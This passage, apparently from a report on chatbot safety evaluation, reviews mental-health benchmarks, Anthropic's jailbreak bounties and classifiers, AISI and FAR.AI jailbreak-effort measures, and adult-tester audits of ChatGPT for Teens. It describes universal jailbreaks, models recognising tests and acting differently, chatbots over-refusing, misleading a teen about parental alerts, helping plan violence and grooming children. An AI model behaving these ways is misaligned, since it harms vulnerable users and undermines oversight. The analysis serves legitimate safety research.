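When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between Best Practice and High Potential for Harm, the best and worst ratings. The rubric probably contributes to this. If the chatbot asks Tomas "Are you going to be all right tonight?", clinicians may disagree about whether that counts as a direct question about his safety. Under Confirms Risk, this one judgement could move the rating from best to worst.

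The automated judges also missed some serious failures, catching between 77% and 85% of the ratings that most clinicians considered High Potential for Harm. GPT-4o, the judge that Bentley and colleagues analysed in most detail, underrated serious harm in 4.5% of its comparisons with individual clinicians and overrated it in 3.9%. These errors nearly cancel out in an average, so the judge is more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for deciding whether one conversation was safe. A developer that blocks a release over a single serious failure would need people to check the conversations the judge passes as well as those it fails.

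Belli and colleagues found that breaking the rubric into narrow questions made ratings more consistent, both among clinicians and between clinicians and model judges. Bentley and colleagues advise developers not to let a model grade itself, and suggest combining several judges. The evidence that models favour themselves when grading is mixed. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely when grading its own conversations, but clinicians also agreed with one another most on those conversations, which may simply have been easier to grade.

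Psychosis-bench has much weaker evidence that its scoring is accurate. One clinician, Au Yeung, wrote and validated the scenarios, but the paper reports no comparison between the scores GPT-4o-mini assigned and clinicians' scores. The differences between the best and worst models are large enough that they are probably real, but the exact scores are less reliable.

### Whether models recognise the test

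Evaluation awareness is harder to assess. Neither VERA-MH nor psychosis-bench checks whether the model has recognised the patient as artificial, although Anthropic has reported that two of its newest models voice such suspicions unusually often. Clinicians noticed that VERA-MH's simulated users repeated themselves and wrote unnaturally, and a language model could notice the same signs.

A model that recognises a test about suicide may respond more carefully than it would to a real user, making the product look safer than it is. But it might also treat the conversation as fiction and go along with a delusion it would have questioned in a real user.

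*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state what they assumed about the user during Spiral-Bench conversations. As the conversations went on, all of the models increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and companionship. Testers could ask in the same way whether a model assumes that the user is simulated, then compare its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't. However, asking might make the model suspect a simulation, and the assumptions it states may not be the ones that shape its replies.

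Tests by Anthropic and by Moore and colleagues reduce the problem more directly by having models continue real conversations. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians invite patients to donate transcripts after episodes that may have involved a chatbot. Testers could use these to check whether simulated patients elicit the same kinds of chatbot failure. The transcripts would need strict privacy protection, and the sample would be self-selected, like the conversations that users shared with Anthropic.

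### Longer tests and measurements of people

Morrin and colleagues want developers to evaluate each conversation as a whole and to report when risk first appears, how it builds and whether safety advice continues. They also suggest checking short tests against occasional, much longer ones, because harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. (Au Yeung co-wrote both this article and psychosis-bench, which the article presents favourably.) Salmani and Lewis's experiment with 51 replies supports using longer tests for misuse, since safety kept falling after the point where most tests stop. Nobody has yet shown which short test with simulated patients best predicts a chatbot's behaviour at 100 exchanges.

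A major developer could easily afford the computing for longer tests. Belli and colleagues estimated that a full VERA-MH run on one company's model cost about $220 in May 2026. A chatbot usually processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the cost rises at most roughly with the square of the length. Conversations of 100 exchanges would be about eight times as long as VERA-MH's average, so a run would cost at most about $14,000. Clinicians' time is scarcer. Bentley and colleagues limited conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the rating work manageable, and agreement between clinicians and an automated judge at that length doesn't establish that the judge can follow 200 messages.

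A transcript can't show everything that matters, because two people may write similar messages while one is calm and the other highly agitated, and someone may stop sleeping or seeing friends without mentioning it. Morrin and colleagues therefore suggest asking people after a short chatbot conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also follow up on their sleep and behaviour. The method is practical, since studies of persuasion already measure similar outcomes. But researchers can't ethically expose someone in crisis to a chatbot that might encourage them, so simulated patients remain safer for the most dangerous cases.

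### Benefits to users and the harm of refusing

A test that measures only harm is not enough to decide whether to release a chatbot. About one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health support, according to a survey cited by Belli and colleagues. Frances and Ramos accept that chatbots can be excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress or mild psychiatric problems. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for mental health treatment reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. That result doesn't show that ChatGPT would do the same, but delaying a useful chatbot also harms people who have no other source of help.

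The drug approval system that Frances recommends weighs benefits against risks. VERA-MH is designed to measure only safety, and a simulated patient cannot get better. To measure benefit, developers would need trials with real people, probably starting with those who have milder problems.

Refusing to engage can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Studies have linked ending psychotherapy early to worse outcomes, and people who contact crisis lines often improve while someone stays with them. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. People who drop out of therapy may already have been doing worse, and a chatbot's refusal may not affect someone the way losing a therapist would.

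Scoring rules can still encourage such refusals. In psychosis-bench, explicitly refusing a harmful request earns the best possible score for that reply, even if the chatbot words the refusal coldly. All 16 scripts also involve a user who is becoming delusional, so a chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor would do very well. VERA-MH handles this better because one persona in ten has no suicide risk, and the rubric marks down false alarms, robotic replies and repeated safety questions. But it usually rates these faults as having low potential for harm, while it rates missing a real risk as high.

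In a single conversation, it is reasonable to worry more about missing a crisis than about asking an unnecessary question, because a missed crisis can be fatal and the question is usually just annoying. But over months of use, someone who gets a hotline number whenever he sounds sad may stop telling the chatbot anything important. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised, low-risk experiments that compare different ways of ending or redirecting a conversation. Developers could then choose a method based on what happened to the participants.

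## Anthropic's classifiers: thousands of hours of attack by outside testers

Unlike tests with simulated patients, Anthropic's tests of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons use paid outsiders who try to defeat the chatbot. These programmes last weeks or months, and Anthropic estimates how many hours the testers spend. Few other developers have published as much about the effort needed to break a safeguard.

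### What the classifiers screen

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the safeguard, a pair of classifiers. One reads the user's message, while the other reads the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example requests and replies for the classifiers to learn from.

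Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get all ten answers about 0.6% of the time. A real attacker could ask again or look up the missing step elsewhere, so the actual protection would be weaker.

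The classifiers are one of several layers of protection. Anthropic's May 2025 report on these safeguards also lists monitoring after the fact, access controls, threat intelligence and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

### How a bounty round works

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. For the first round on its classifiers, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, taking into account their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Some were professors or professional red-teamers, and others were newcomers. Earlier participants returned for a later round, which experienced jailbreakers could also apply to join, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

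Participants receive a fixed list of questions that the chatbot should not answer, ten in the first round and eight in more recent ones. In the first round they also learned how the defence was built. They look for one approach that gets detailed answers to the whole list. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the approach got the chatbot to answer.

To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a model without safety training and turned its replies into a checklist for each question. An automated judge then counted how many checklist items appeared in a participant's answer. An answer earned money if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. This made the test harder for the classifiers, because a real attacker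 gets no such feedback and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic set out plans to update the classifiers regularly with findings from bounties and other red-teaming, and to test them against newly discovered attacks. Its ongoing bounty covers systems already in use. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the bounty also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. This is useful because if someone needs 30 hours to get past a classifier, the company has that long to catch them.

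### The first private round and the public challenge

About 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

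Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The researchers counted the blocks of time when each account was active and adjusted the total using participants' own reports of their hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant, though they warn that self-reporting may have inflated it. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000, or roughly $20 per estimated hour, which is far less than a well-funded group could spend.

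The prototype classifiers withstood attack partly because they blocked so much. They refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used them in a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a collection of attacks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. But the bounty participants had not tested that version, and a stored collection of attacks does not adapt to a new defence.

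The choice of questions also affected the result. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so ten easier questions might have yielded a universal jailbreak. But Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, with answers that scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

One report did at first seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an error in the software around the classifier, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They reasonably did not count this against the classifier, but a real attacker would still have benefited. Anthropic later found a much larger gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers did not run on contractors' chats with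 its models from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that thousands of hours of attacks on the classifiers would not reveal.

In February 2025 Anthropic held a public challenge, and this time participants defeated the system. Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in a private round therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will withstand new attackers.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer system that judges each reply together with the request that led to it. A first check, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month, recording its decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

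The researchers compared four versions in bounty rounds with eight questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
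| Reply judged with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single finding. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the production version and the two-stage version could easily be due to chance. The four versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

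Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define it in a footnote as an attack that works on a majority of the questions, but their main claim for the production version is that no attack got answers to all eight. The one high-risk attack got answers to at least six, so it would qualify under the footnote's definition.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty fully defeated the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had only the bounty result would have overestimated that version's strength.

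An attack that gets through may still produce poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### What a tester-hour measures

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, but the person who found its one high-risk weakness needed only 30. The total measures the whole group's effort per discovery, including the time of many people who found nothing. A developer worried about a determined attacker should pay more attention to the finder's time, which shows what one capable person can do.

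Testers also use their hours differently. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average nearly two a minute, so some participants were probably sending messages by script. If so, a logged hour may contain a few minutes of human thought and a long automated run. Developers should publish the number of attempts and the time to each success alongside the total hours, as Cunningham and colleagues largely do.

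### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including state-backed teams. Anthropic would judge success through a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

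On 19 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Both covered the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations in all. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

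The best human submission is a demanding standard, because meeting it means beating the most successful of many participants every time. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself. It plans to publish a fuller account, but the announcement does not explain how it scored submissions against each other, what the automated system cost to run, or whether the system had inside knowledge of the classifiers.

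The reward rules may have helped the automated system. In the first bounty, participants were paid once an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. If the 2026 bounties had the same rule, the automated system may have won some comparisons by continuing after a person would have stopped. It could also have won some without defeating the classifier, because a partial answer only had to be slightly better than a weak human one.

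The 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, and a program can make many attempts at once, so nobody can convert them into tester-hours without knowing how many copies ran and how fast. The published comparison covers only biological weapons, although the original goal also included chemical ones. It compares each side's best answers and does not show how varied their attacks were, so human testers may still find kinds of weakness that the program misses.

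If the result holds up, Anthropic can attack each new version of its classifiers for two days and have time to fix it before release. It could also retest after every fix, which is hard with a bounty that lasts months. The result also makes past human testing less reassuring, because attackers can use automation too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

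### How long British government experts need

AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. The same team tests many models, so its times are easier to compare than times from bounties with different participants. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of this work. According to AISI's summary, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

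That is progress, but an expert could still succeed within about a working day. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and protection varies substantially between developers and types of misuse, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes.

The more recent figures concern cyberattacks. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, explains in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that they normally share what they find and the company reports back after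 trying to fix it. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours.

These hours are not equivalent to a bounty participant's. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave British and American government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks faster. Anthropic also found that long collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation, because the testers came to know the system well. An expert's six hours on a new model may therefore depend on years of earlier practice.

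Money may be a better measure of attack effort than hours when programs do most of the attacking. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, built from publicly documented techniques. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

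FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard, and the GPT-5.6 results show why. AISI's experts broke through that model's cyber safeguards before launch, while FAR.AI's more basic search later found no way through. OpenAI's fixes between the two tests and the attackers' different levels of skill may each explain part of the difference. FAR.AI also has a prior connection to one of the companies it ranks, having red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

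The industry is starting to consider effort when it rates jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures, including how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft covers only cyber misuse and is open for comment until 21 December.

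### Why harm to users is harder to test this way

No comparable count of hours exists for the safeguards meant to protect someone like Tomas. One reason is that companies and governments see weapons as a possible cause of catastrophe. Anthropic's scaling policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, including the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, and AISI works with Britain's national security agencies. Anthropic tests its self-harm safeguards mainly with scenarios graded by a model. Its public bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes harmful replies, which people can report by email instead.

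Weapons tests are also easier to score, because a prohibited question has an answer and a judge can compare a participant's result with what a model without safeguards would have written. The right reply to Tomas depends on what he said earlier. Clinicians may disagree about whether a reply was a failure, so a company can't easily offer $15,000 for finding one.

Stopping the conversation is usually a safe response to a weapons request. A classifier that is slightly too strict will annoy some chemistry students, and the developer can measure how often this happens in ordinary traffic. But stopping a conversation with a suicidal user may cause the harm the classifier was meant to prevent.

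The biggest obstacle is that a bounty attracts attackers, who use a chatbot differently from a lonely teenager. They will search for any strange conversation that produces a failure, however rare it would be in ordinary use.

### What a bounty for harm to users would need

A developer could narrow this gap by paying only for failures in conversations that a real user might have. Clinicians would first read only the user's messages and decide whether they were believable. They would then check the chatbot's replies for a short list of serious failures, such as giving information about self-harm methods or ignoring a clear statement of suicidal intent. Judging less clear-cut failures would still require the broader scoring guides that clinicians have developed for simulated patients.

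The developer would next have to find out how common each failure is. Suppose a participant shows that the chatbot helps Tomas write the message telling his brother to stay away. The developer could run the same conversation a hundred times, and then a hundred variations in which a simulated Tomas uses different words. The problem is urgent if the chatbot fails in 60 of them, whereas a single failure is a real but much rarer weakness. Weapons bounties can largely skip this step because one reusable jailbreak is already a serious problem.

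Rewards would also have to cover over-refusal, including believable conversations in which the chatbot abandons or needlessly alarms someone. Otherwise the developer could end the payouts by making the chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad.

The testing would also need accounts with some history in the app itself. A hundred people can produce 3,000 hours of attack in a week, but they can't give an account three months of use in that time. Participants might instead keep an account for several weeks and talk to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, which would take few tester-hours but a lot of calendar time.

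Participants would need more protection than those in a weapons bounty. People who have been through a crisis know best what a believable conversation sounds like, but spending 30 hours writing as a suicidal person could harm them. A developer could limit their hours, provide support and let them advise on simulated users instead of playing the part.

Automated systems could then do most of the searching, as they have begun to do for weapons. The plausibility check would matter even more, because a program rewarded only for producing failures will increasingly produce conversations that nobody would have.

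## ChatGPT for Teens: outside tests with new and older accounts

A bounty for harm to users would need accounts with some history, and one outside group has already tested ChatGPT on such accounts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a study by the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, mostly from accounts registered with ages from 13 to 17. They sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers on 18 August, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

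Adult testers posed as teenagers and used ChatGPT itself with its default settings. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and four medical experts judged the quality of the replies. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer something safer.

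The Institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

### No alerts on new accounts

For the alert test, the researchers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each one to a parent's account before the conversations began. They invented four girls aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself, one was restricting her food and one was purging. Testers played each girl for under five minutes on one account and for 15, 30 and 45 minutes on others. They also played two of the girls for an hour. No parent account received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures and the girls revealed more as it went on.

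Alerts did arrive during the Institute's broader mental health testing, on two accounts with much more history.

| | New accounts | Account used before the launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered age | 13 to 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Subscription | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Use | One conversation each, up to an hour | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 541 | 251 |
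| Alerts | None | Two | Two |
| Delay | – | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on that subject |

The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The new accounts were free and the older ones paid, so the two groups differ in more than age. One of the later alerts is also dated 28 August, three days after the post-launch tests began. Unless testers had already been using that account, it had a few days of history rather than weeks.

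The other later alert, about disordered eating, is dated 11 September. OpenAI had announced this type of alert in August but switched it on only on 10 September, so no account could have triggered one before then, however long its history. The date also matters for the new accounts, because two of the four girls had eating disorders and the Institute doesn't say when it ran each conversation.

When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it also pointed out that parent and teenage accounts have to be linked for about three hours before an alert can go out. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, but the Institute doesn't say how many of each. The Institute stood by its interpretation.

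Even a few eligible accounts would be informative. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of seeing no alerts across six accounts would be less than 2%. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a first crisis on a new account will reliably trigger an alert, provided that at least several accounts were past the three-hour mark. It gives much weaker support for the idea that an account needs weeks of history to trigger one.

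### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). If so, it argued, the tests can't establish whether alerts work as designed. OpenAI also said it believes technical errors kept some safety features from activating, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026).

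According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the Institute replied that, before testing, it had confirmed with OpenAI that the teenage features were fully launched. If that confirmation came before 25 August, the eating-disorder alerts can't have been fully launched at that point.

OpenAI's objection is fair, but it applies only to the alerts. ChatGPT's replies to a teenager in crisis don't depend on how long a parent's account has been linked. The delay is also a weakness in the product, since a parent who links the accounts out of fear for their child that night may get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI updated its help pages after the Institute's tests, and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now warns that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available and are not real-time monitoring.

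### What a fresh account leaves out

A safeguard that depends on history responds to both the user's latest message and earlier activity on the account, and a new account has none. OpenAI has not published its actual rule, but a hypothetical one might add one point to a score for each worrying conversation, remove points after a month, and send a case to human reviewers at five points. Under that rule, a new account with one terrible conversation would have only one point, and the tester would record a complete failure. The same safeguard might work well for a boy who had been writing such messages all month. A tester who used only his account would make the opposite mistake and report that the alerts work.

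Such a rule might have caught Adam Raine's case, since OpenAI's system allegedly flagged his messages for months, but it would do little for a teenager whose first crisis is the worst one.

The Institute's older accounts weren't typical either. One had a history of prompts on 13 clinical conditions, which no real 13-year-old has. The more common case is a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then writes that she wants to die. The Institute suspects she would be no better protected than a new user, because her history is about homework. It didn't test this, although that comparison would have been the most useful one in the study.

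Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions when they spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the number of messages in one chat, not time spent in the app. A tester who ran only one very long chat would have concluded that the reminders work, without seeing that they can fail to appear when a user switches between chats.

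To test age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and spent seven days writing about puberty, lockers and middle-school homework, in about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a system that uses how long an account has existed as a signal. But the testers also wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies while leaving the adult settings in place. The system shouldn't need months of data to act on that statement, at least by asking for proof of age.

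A tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget the disclosures. ChatGPT replied that it had removed them from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Outsiders can't tell whether the request also erased anything that the alerts or safety summaries would have used.

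### A gap in protection or a high threshold

The missing alerts may mean that the safeguard has a gap where parents most expect protection. Education Week reports the Institute's concern that an alert based on weeks of trouble could come too late for a teenager in an acute crisis. The Institute has tested faster systems in mental health apps made for teenagers, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users, who presumably sign up expecting to talk about mental health.

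OpenAI may instead have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Teenagers quote song lyrics, write stories and exaggerate, and ChatGPT is so widely used that even a small error rate would frighten many families unnecessarily. A correct alert can also do harm. The suicidal girl in the Institute's test lives with an abusive father, who might receive the alert. A teenager who feels watched can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, although OpenAI tells the parent that the accounts have been unlinked.

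A high threshold would explain why parents got no alert after one ambiguous remark, but it does not explain well why they got none after an hour of explicit requests for help with suicide. Human review should also allow the automated stage to be fairly sensitive, because staff can discard false alarms before they reach a parent. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and said this was better than staying silent.

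A third possibility is a technical fault, as OpenAI has suggested. Testers could separate these explanations by linking every pair of accounts at least a day in advance and varying only the account's history and the type of disclosure. Some accounts would be empty, some would hold six weeks of homework, and some six weeks of gradually worsening messages. On each kind of account, half the testers would make an explicit disclosure and half an ambiguous one. Alerts for explicit disclosures on every kind of account would point to a threshold based on severity. Alerts only on the accounts with worsening messages would confirm the Institute's suspicion. If no account produced an alert, a fault would be the most likely explanation.

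Whatever the cause, ChatGPT shouldn't mislead users about the alerts. In September, it told a tester using a linked account registered to a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were on.

### Missed referrals and better answers

The psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 different mental health prompts as needing a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. After the launch, ChatGPT included such a resource in 74% of its replies to these prompts and omitted it for about 52 of them.

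| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts and may not be meaningful. The change in how often replies named a hotline is larger and varies widely by topic. The share fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on drug use prompts. These large shifts suggest that OpenAI changed something specific, but not necessarily the teenage settings. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may also have changed between July and September.

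On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource in 88% of replies in both periods. The Institute requires 95% for its most severe categories of harm because a miss can be fatal, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. However, its testers scored each reply separately, so a reply would apparently count as a miss even if ChatGPT had given the hotline two messages earlier. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD that didn't need one, and the Institute worries that teenagers will stop reading referrals that appear so often.

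ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. The VERA-MH tests found the same weakness in other chatbots. A chatbot that asks fewer questions will also collect less of the history that a later alert might depend on.

Several protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally gave no self-harm methods and no plans for restricting food. The clinical reviewers considered much of its crisis advice sound. When a tester playing a girl with an eating disorder described near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat, ChatGPT identified the physical danger and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The alerts that did arrive after the launch also came faster than in an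 earlier round of tests by Common Sense Media (2025), when they often took more than 24 hours.

Some failures would have been hard to find without long conversations in the product itself. Deep into a conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT showed the tester an A/B test asking which of two replies she preferred. OpenAI is unlikely to learn which reply was safer from the choice of a teenager in that state. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, the app showed a request for an App Store rating.

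### Two other tests by adults posing as minors

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the chatbots would help. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

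For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action worked with the Heat Initiative to study Character.AI, a platform where users talk to bots that play celebrities and fictional characters. Researchers opened five accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular bots for each. They talked to every bot for 15 minutes, dropped those that gave only perfunctory replies, and had further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, including 296 involving grooming or sexual exploitation.

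| | Common Sense Media | CNN and CCDH | ParentsTogether Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT, before and after a launch | Ten chatbots | 50 bots on Character.AI |
| Accounts | New and older, some linked to a parent | Posing as 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland | Five new child accounts |
| Amount of testing | Over 4,000 prompts; alert conversations of up to an hour | Over 700 replies | About 50 hours |
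| Scoring | Share of replies with a crisis resource; alerts received | Whether replies helped, refused or discouraged | Number of harmful replies |

The violence test covered many combinations of chatbot and scenario but collected few replies for each. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 replies in total, or about four per chatbot in each scenario. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Four replies are too few to estimate a failure rate for one scenario, but the test is enough to show a serious problem in chatbots that helped in nearly every case, as Perplexity and Meta AI did. Account history matters less here, because a chatbot should refuse to help plan a school shooting however old the account is.

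The Character.AI test has many more hours per product, but its headline figure of one harmful reply every five minutes isn't a failure rate, because the researchers didn't report the total number of replies, dropped the dullest bots and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also opened a new private browser window for each conversation, so the 50 hours consist of separate conversations of an hour or less and can't show what happens when a lonely child returns to the same bot every evening. When the researchers took a break, they did notice that many bots sent messages asking them to come back, and all the researchers felt some compulsion to keep talking.

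The tests are not entirely independent. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped ParentsTogether Action categorise the harmful replies and also advises the Youth AI Safety Institute, according to Common Sense Media.

Using adults avoids exposing children to the replies the researchers are looking for, but an adult following a script may be much more explicit than a real teenager. If an hour of open disclosures produces no alert, hints from a guarded 14-year-old are unlikely to produce one, which makes a failure more convincing. A pass would be less reassuring, because the chatbot would not have been tested on hints.

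### What outside testers cannot do

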